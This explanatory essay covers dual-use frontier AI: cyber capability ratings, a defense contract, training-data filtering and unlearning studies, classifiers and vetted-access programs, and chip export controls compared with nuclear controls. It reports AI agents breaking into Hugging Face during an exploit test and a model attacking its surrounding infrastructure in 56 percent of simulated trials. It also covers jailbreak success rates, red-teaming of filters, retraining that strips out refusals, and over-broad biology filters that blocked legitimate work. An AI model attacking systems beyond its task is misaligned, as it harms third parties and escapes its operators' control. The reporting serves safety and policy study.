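GPT-6.2 Astra became available to anyone with a suitable subscription on 17 November. AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, so the released model may differ slightly. Through the API, it costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. GPT-6 Astra had been public since 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of that model rated its cyber capability "Critical", making it the first model to get that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

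The public product differs from the one AISI tested mainly in its safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate filters on the traffic, and looks for signs of misuse afterward. It also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that seem risky. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prompts in OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks, which are designed to get around refusals, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters might have stopped some of the 8.5 percent that it did not refuse. A determined attacker can also try many times, at the risk of losing the account.

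Stricter model safeguards also hinder defenders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing. This is hard to avoid when defenders and attackers both ask a model to find vulnerabilities and prove that they can be exploited. OpenAI responds by giving vetted customers wider access, which requires it to judge the customer as well as the request.

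### A contract with the armed forces

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified work at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's account of the deal, describes changes to where the models run, who oversees them and what the customer may do with them. OpenAI would not supply models without safety training or with "guardrails off." The models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could keep operating and updating its filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would work with the government.

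The contract allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes." OpenAI lists three prohibited uses: mass surveillance within the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the prohibition depends partly on the department's own policy. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, and that later changes would not loosen it. In March the company added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

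Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped short of the complete ban on use in fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI argues that its arrangement makes such use impossible anyway, because the model would have to run on the weapon. That argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected, which could in principle receive its orders from a model in a distant data center. The model's location would not prevent this, though OpenAI's filters and staff might still catch it.

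Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, these terms allow or forbid a use according to its purpose. OpenAI has an advantage over a chemical inspector because it runs the model and can check what customers ask for. The developer of an open-weight model cannot check what an army asks for once the army has downloaded the model.

DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks "for lawful operational use." The department excluded Anthropic after a dispute with the company over ethical limits on using AI in war and surveillance.

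### Whether a model is a weapon

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, write that armed forces could use AI in autonomous weapons but that it "is not itself a weapon." They expect most applications to be commercial, or military but unrelated to weapons, such as software that helps commanders make decisions. They take seriously the worry that AI could teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction, but think it is uncertain whether this danger is real. They note that more physics PhDs would also make it easier for a country to get such weapons, yet governments do not regulate degrees like weapons.

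They are right about what developers set out to build. Forge's definition would also count a general model as a dual-use item, since weapons are not its primary purpose. But someone who wants to prevent harm needs to know what an attacker with the model would still lack, and this varies enormously by kind of harm.

An attacker seeking a nuclear weapon would lack nearly everything needed to build one. Outsiders could work out a credible bomb design long before AI existed, so a model adds little to the design work. Its advice on building centrifuges might help more, but the attacker would still need the uranium and the enrichment plant.

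Materials are less of an obstacle for a biological weapon than for a nuclear one, so practical skill makes up a larger share of what an attacker lacks. A model that can explain why an experiment failed might supply some of that skill. The attacker would still have to obtain the organism, do the laboratory work and spread the agent effectively. It is uncertain how much a model would shorten that work, but it could help more than with nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical capabilities separately from cybersecurity, which makes sense because the steps left to an attacker are so different.

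A computer intrusion takes place entirely in software. In AISI's test, the models needed only a computer, a connection to the network and a goal. A criminal would also have to choose a target and find a way to profit from it, but would not need rare material or a laboratory. For this kind of harm, a model with ordinary tools can be enough, at least against a network that nobody is actively defending. Horowitz and Kahn were writing ten months before any model had completed even AISI's weakly defended network, when their view was easier to hold. The network's owner would need the same protection whether such a model is regarded as a weapon or as something more like a hired burglar.

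Comparing an AI model to a weapon also assumes that someone aims the model. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. In one incident, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their ability to write exploits. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 percent of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Forge's test of threat depends on finding a group that intends harm, so it would miss cases like these.

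### Drone guidance and targeting

A better objection to the idea that one model serves everyone is that much military AI is specialized. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, onboard software may have to steer the drone toward a truck for the last few hundred meters. That software must run on a small chip and process many images a second. It cannot summarize a document or find a flaw in a program, and a frontier language model would be far too large and slow to replace it.

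Such a system is usually built around an image-recognition model that picks out objects in video. Similar civilian models count cars at junctions and warn drivers about pedestrians. To convert one, engineers collect and label pictures of the targets, often from a thermal camera. They train the existing model further on these pictures, connect its output to the flight controls, and test the drone. Once the pictures are ready, training may take about a day on a single graphics card. The other steps usually take longer, especially if the drone has to work in smoke, at night or against camouflage.

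Civilian and military versions of an AI model share their methods and often their starting weights, but the finished systems differ. Reactors and warheads are related in a similar way, although AI has no equivalent of the enrichment plant in between. The best-known shared starting point is probably YOLO, a fast image-recognition program that anyone can download. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, announced in 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research because of its military applications and the risks to privacy.

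Targeting systems combine general-purpose software with parts specific to the military. One part may find vehicles in aerial photographs, much as an insurer's software finds damaged roofs, while other parts combine the results with intercepted messages and rank possible targets. In 2017, Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven apply image recognition to drone footage. It decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after employees protested. Much of the project's underlying software was not specific to the military, unlike the labeled footage and the connection to weapons.

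General models can do some of the ranking and summarizing without retraining, and Chinese military experts have this kind of work in mind for DeepSeek. General models can also speed up the conversion of specialized systems, because an engineer can use one to write much of the code and label many of the pictures.

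## Attempts to make a civilian-only AI model

Uranium enriched to 4.5 percent can fuel a power station but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Several research groups have tried to build the AI equivalent, a model that does ordinary work well but lacks the abilities a weapon maker or criminal would want. A developer can remove hazardous text from the training data, suppress or delete knowledge in the weights, train the model to refuse, put filters around it, or give different users different versions.

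None of these methods makes a model strictly civilian. An army's hospital or planning staff could still use a model trained without any text about dangerous viruses. Developers are trying to prevent particular harms, mainly biological weapons and computer intrusion.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A model learns facts from its training text, so the most direct way to keep facts out of it is to remove the text that contains them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of the small DeepSeek version that runs on one gaming graphics card. The goal was to produce models that could handle ordinary subjects but had learned little of the virology and laboratory technique that might help someone make a biological weapon.

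Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous subjects. More than nine-tenths of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to discard. Together, the two stages used less than 1 percent as much compute as training. For the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase.

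The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and in a harder version of the test scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge outside biology.

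O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing material back. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. They concede that this is not much in absolute terms. The attempt took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

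When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but probably less true of a long task that draws on many papers.

The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the hazardous facts, store those facts in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts.

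### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data discards useful text and can still miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. Models can learn from sentences like these. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that occasionally quoted French, and the model learned some basic French.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data token by token. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to preserve the models' ability in biology, a closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. The researchers then either replaced those tokens with a blank or left them in the text without training the model to predict them.

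The researchers measured how much filtering weakened a model by how little compute an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute with token filtering and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

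Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it.

### Suppressing or deleting knowledge in the weights

Developers can also train a model on everything and then try to delete a subject, which researchers call unlearning. This is cheaper than training a new model from scratch, but the deletion tends to be shallow. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo the existing methods. The deleted knowledge quickly returned even when the team trained their models on harmless Wikipedia text, while models whose original training data had been filtered did not acquire it. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own records could therefore undo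 a deletion by accident.

Other groups intervene during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines knowledge of a subject to a marked set of weights, which the developer can later erase. In a test on Wikipedia articles, with biology as the unwanted subject, this method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping everything else. It is also less affected by labeling mistakes, because an unlabeled biology article still mainly changes the marked weights, whereas the whole model learns from an article that a filter misses.

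Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They first remove the documents with the most medical content, which make up 20 percent of the training text. Ordinary training makes a model better at predicting text. Once every 50 steps, they take a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting medicine. To measure how long the effect lasts, they count how much medical text a model must train on before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters:

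| Method | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then deletion after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Suppression did some damage to biology, but far less than to medicine. Its advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from about 3 times for the smallest model to about 20 times for the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the original training text, or the length of a few hundred journal articles.

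Document filtering stops working after 0.10 million tokens of further training here, but it held up through 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and subjects differ, but much of the gap probably comes from using different measures. A model can learn the vocabulary and layout of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it can answer questions about the facts in them. Neither figure shows how much further training would make a model useful to someone building a weapon.

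### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

An ability is separable if a developer can remove it and leave the rest of the model nearly intact. Separability is a matter of degree and varies a lot between fields.

Much hazardous knowledge about pathogens consists of particular facts, such as which change to a virus had which effect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on such facts because they are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. Few other tasks depend on them, so a model can write a contract or explain photosynthesis without having seen a paper on enhanced viruses.

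Skill at attacking software is mostly skill at programming. For example, to write a safe version of the picture viewer that trusts the size stated in a file, a model has to check that size, and to see why the check matters, it has to understand what happens to the computer's memory without it. An attacker starts from the same understanding. A developer could remove articles about hacking from the training data, but the model would still learn how memory works from programming manuals, bug reports and millions of ordinary programs. Removing those as well would stop the model from attacking software, but it would also leave the model unable to write software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and gives offensive and defensive hacking as its example.

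*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment that gave AI agents 15 hacking challenges with varying amounts of written guidance. The agents succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts with minimal instructions and in 39 with more than 4,000 lines of instructions. On another benchmark, written guidance raised scores by 51.9 percentage points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. The hacking sample is small, and agents that already succeed in most attempts have little room to improve. Still, this pattern would be expected if health tasks depend heavily on facts that can be written down, while programming tasks depend on skills the model already has. It also fits the result with passages in the prompt, since missing facts are much easier to supply than missing skill.

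Biology also involves reasoning, so the contrast is only partial. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this type of virus to deliver gene therapy. The models outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them specifically for this task. The company warned that the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses. Filtering out papers on dangerous viruses might not remove an ability that comes from general biology and good reasoning. As models get better at reasoning, hazardous biology may become harder to separate from useful biology.

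Filtering also seems to work poorly on behavior that needs no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it than models trained on it, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to such text to learn to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors.

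### Refusals and filters

Rathi and Radford argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in its main training. A developer that cannot remove an ability can try to control when the model uses it, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. The ability remains in the weights, though, so a little retraining can undo the refusals, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

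Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is filtered by classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company deliberately made the classifiers broad, and at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

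Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the filters, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

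A company can adjust filters without retraining the model. Anthropic used filters to separate permitted from forbidden biology in Fable 5, so it could change the boundary within weeks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months after the release, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Virology and toxicology remained off limits.

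### Different versions for vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to its strongest models so they can find and fix weaknesses in important software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the project began with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms, and that in June Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

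Since June the partners have had access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. The company can therefore separate uses by field even though everyone uses the same weights. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes the same arrangement for the November models and invites organizations in both fields to apply for Mythos.

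OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving from restricting what its models can do toward checking who uses the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI reserves one version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted users. It scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, only slightly above the 81.8 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5 that OpenAI sells to everyone, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

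These programs work somewhat like Britain's licenses for Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, in that the license holder has to be trustworthy and someone has to be able to check. OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. That can happen when a customer reaches the model through another company's platform. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. Vetting can still fail if an approved user becomes dishonest or loses control of an account.

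### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In a 30 November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

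If Anthropic had been able to train the dangerous abilities out of its new models without damaging the models, weak filters would not have been a reason to hold them back. The pause is therefore good evidence that at least one leading developer relies partly on safeguards outside the weights to separate safe from dangerous use. A stronger model also needs stronger filters. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in a thousand may be acceptable when the answer is of little use to an attacker, but not when it is a working exploit.

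Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the protections its developers build and how they test them. This is a reasonable description of a model that runs on its developer's computers, but misuse of a model that anyone can download also depends on how users change it.

### When the weights are public

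Publishing the weights affects each method differently:

| Method | Where it acts | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out hazardous text | Training data | The gap remains until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Suppressing or confining knowledge | Weights, during training | The gap remains and may last longer, but the evidence comes from small models |
| Deleting knowledge | Weights, after training | A little further training can bring the knowledge back |
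| Refusal training | Weights, after training | The refusals come with the file, but users can train them away |
| Filters | Software around the model | Users can run the model without them |
| Versions for vetted users | Accounts and contracts | The developer cannot restrict a published version to vetted users |

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering for this reason. Evo 2, trained on genomes, and ESM3-open, trained on proteins, both have public weights. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that further training on the missing genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. But nobody knows how good the model would have been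 without filtering, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost ability the extra training restored.

Since the computing is cheap, the main obstacle may be finding the right text. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its tests and accompanying documents, which cover more than biology and are fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think a collection of truly dangerous documents would be considerably harder to assemble because it would take expertise, though they have not tested how good the collection would need to be. A small group without biologists could find this difficult, but a national weapons laboratory already employs people who could write the documents.

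## AI chips compared with uranium and centrifuges

If developers cannot make a powerful model that is useful only to civilians, governments could try to control who can train one. They already limit who can build nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. According to AI Frontiers, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has pointed to the IAEA as a guide for governing AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have made similar suggestions. An agency like the IAEA needs something to count, and the usual candidate for AI is compute.

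### The case for treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" to keep the chips away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by restricting their most critical ingredients, and the paper argues that compute is the critical ingredient of AI. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. The paper also cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Officials can license and trace the physical chips that provide compute, which they can't do with an algorithm.

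Under the plan, anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a license that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Sellers with a good record could skip the license if they reported every resale. Officers would visit buyers to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that chips declared obsolete were no longer in use.

Unlike uranium, chips could also enforce some of the rules themselves. Firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could estimate a chip's position from the time signals take to reach it from known landmarks. The estimate would be accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. Firmware could then shut down a chip in the wrong country. It could also require a chip's permission to run to be renewed regularly, or block connections to chips that are not on an approved list. Hendrycks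 and colleagues do not expect these measures to be perfect, and see them as an addition to export controls.

Some who compare AI chips with uranium think even rivals would cooperate to secure them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. By the same logic, China has reasons to guard its own AI chips. But current American controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China itself, and China has no reason to help with that.

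### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make a more cautious case. They compare compute with the other things that go into a model, and with the trained model itself, on four properties that make something easier to govern:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
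| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

**Detectability** is high for frontier model training because so many chips in one place draw a lot of power. A server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A single chip is much harder to find because it is small and, unlike uranium, gives off no radiation that a border officer could detect.

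**Excludability** means that the owner can keep others from using something. A chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. But anyone who has read about an algorithm can use it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

**Quantifiability** is high because officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and rate of data exchange. Officials can therefore write precise rules, but manufacturers can use those rules to design chips that fall just outside the limits. The first American limits, in 2022, applied only to chips that were fast both at processing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which processed as fast as the H100 but had slower links, until the American government tightened the rule a year later.

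**Supply chain concentration** means that very few companies can make the product. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips designed by other companies. Only the Dutch company ASML can make the lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the circuits. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

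Horowitz and Kahn, who objected to the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers, agreed in mid-2025 that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia were still dominant. Nvidia's position is less secure now that Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but both companies also rely on TSMC to make them. The main uncertainty at the end of 2026 is how many chips China will be able to make for itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the United States enforces strict controls, the American total in 2030 could be 17 times the Chinese total with slow growth in China's chip production, or 5 times with fast growth.

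All four grades for compute are "high," but concentration could weaken within a few years. Detectability is high for large clusters but low for chips being shipped to a buyer.

### A chip is more like a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare two production chains, one for uranium and one for AI. Miners dig up ore and turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, which is then enriched. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which companies use to train a model. In this version of the comparison, chips correspond to yellowcake.

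A footnote corrects this. Yellowcake becomes part of the enriched product, but no part of a chip ends up in the model. The chip is where the processing happens, so it resembles a centrifuge, and a data center full of chips resembles an enrichment plant. The material that goes in is data. The rest of the comparison follows from there:

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
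| Natural uranium | Training data | Anyone can copy data, and much of it is public |
| Centrifuge | Chip | The chip is also needed to run the finished model |
| Enrichment plant | Data center | A data center can switch to unrelated work almost at once |
| Separative work | Operations | The same number of operations can produce a better or worse model |
| Enriched uranium | Weights | Copying the weights leaves the original intact |

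Controls on chips are closer to controls on centrifuge technology than to controls on uranium, which limits how far the IAEA's methods can be applied to them. IAEA inspectors can calculate how much uranium-235 should be in a plant because the atoms that enter must either stay there or leave. Computation leaves no such material to measure. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center can learn how much computation it could do in a year, but not how much it did or what the computation was for.

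The comparison between separative work and computing operations is more accurate. Both measure how much processing a job takes, and adding centrifuges or chips shortens the time needed to enrich uranium or train a model. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes 5,400 SWU. A plant whose centrifuges each do 5 SWU a year would need about 1,080 machines to finish in a year, or about 4,400 to finish in 90 days.

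A given amount of separative work, with a given feed and tails, always yields the same amount of enriched uranium, but the number of operations used to train a model is a much less reliable guide to its capability. Better data or a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Sastry and colleagues point out that the usual formulas predict a model's average accuracy at guessing the next word well, but are less reliable for particular tasks. The strong correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is between compute and general benchmark scores, so it does not show how much compute a model needs before it can help with a biological weapon.

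An AI chip can be reused for further training runs, while a bomb uses up its uranium. But chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones arrive, whereas a stolen stock of enriched uranium remains dangerous indefinitely because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A shipment of chips that gets through therefore matters less as time passes, though stopping it still delays the buyer.

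A model's weights are the closest match for enriched uranium, because they are the product of training and the part that someone would steal. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American export controls still cover chips, which are the equivalent of centrifuges, but no longer include a specific control on weights.

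### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on their speed and on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations / (operations per second × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At 40 percent utilization, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs

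10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

These chips and their servers would draw about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling. The chips alone would cost about a billion dollars at $30,000 each, a typical price when the H100 was new.

Nvidia's Rubin chip, from 2026, does about 4 × 10^15 operations per second in the same arithmetic. The same run then needs only a quarter as many chips:

| Time allowed | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
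|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 chips | 24,000 chips |
| 90 days | 32,000 chips | 8,000 chips |
| One year | 7,900 chips | 2,000 chips |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic and utilization that stays at 40 percent, which is harder to achieve on larger clusters. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers, so an operation is a less fixed unit than an SWU. Any rule that counts operations has to specify the precision.

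The table also shows why a limit on the number of chips would soon be out of date. In 2022, a cluster of 8,000 chips took a year to do this job, and 8,000 current chips would take about three months. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such limits at least once a year. For most of the past decade, faster chips did not make training clusters smaller, because the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. Companies made up the difference by buying more chips. The clusters a government has to find may stay large if it only cares about the largest models of the day, but the cluster needed to produce a model with a particular dangerous ability will shrink.

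A terrorist group is unlikely to spend a billion dollars on chips and run them for three months, with or without export controls. It would more likely download a model or pay for access to one. Controls on training chips can still help indirectly, by limiting the number of developers whose models the group might obtain. The controls matter more directly for a state, which could afford the chips.

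### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Horowitz and Kahn think AI differs from nuclear technology in its generality, in how easily governments can exclude others from it, and in its strategic value.

They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is still the bomb, whereas AI has uses in almost every part of the economy. They are right that this makes controls on AI chips do more harm to civilian users. A country that cannot buy centrifuges can still buy reactor fuel, but a country that cannot buy AI chips has fewer of them for its hospitals and banks as well as for its army. Sastry and colleagues would limit this harm by exempting small amounts of compute and chips not meant for AI from any controls. A hospital could then still run a downloaded model on eight chips. The exemption would not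 help a large civilian company that wants to train its own model, because its data center looks much like one an army would use.

They argue that nothing in AI is as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. Expertise only slightly behind the best is already spreading quickly. Export controls also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. They think the controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

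The two cases are more alike than part of this argument implies. Natural uranium is fairly common, and more than a dozen countries have mined it, although Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials found in few places. Most countries lack the plant to enrich it. Nuclear controls, like chip controls, therefore depend on limiting who can carry out a difficult manufacturing process. They have not always worked either, since Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built centrifuges from stolen designs. Sastry and colleagues agree that chip controls may affect when others get an ability more than whether they get it.

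The stronger part of the objection is that the market for AI chips is much larger. Few people have a legitimate reason to buy an enrichment centrifuge, so an unexpected order stands out. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year to ordinary companies, so a smuggler's order looks much like the others.

Horowitz and Kahn say that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. They say AI is more like aircraft or electricity, where the strategic benefit depends on how good the technology is and how much of it a country has. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

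If this is right, leaky controls make more sense for chips than for uranium. A nuclear inspector who misses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 may have missed enough for a bomb. A few thousand smuggled chips add a little to what a large country already has, and a government that stops half the smuggling gets roughly half the benefit of stopping all of it. But for some abilities, a small improvement seems to be enough to turn failure into success. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, one generation of OpenAI's models failed in every run and the next succeeded in every run it completed. A government trying to keep that ability from criminals would need to stop more than half of the attempts to get it.

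Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies and agencies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as models for AI. These organizations are good at making widely available products safe to use, but they were not designed to keep a technology from a hostile government, which is the main purpose of the American chip controls.

### Chips smuggled into China

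In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the controls (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The figure came from the firm's own model of where every AI chip is made and sent. It excluded chips that Nvidia had designed to fit within the American limits.

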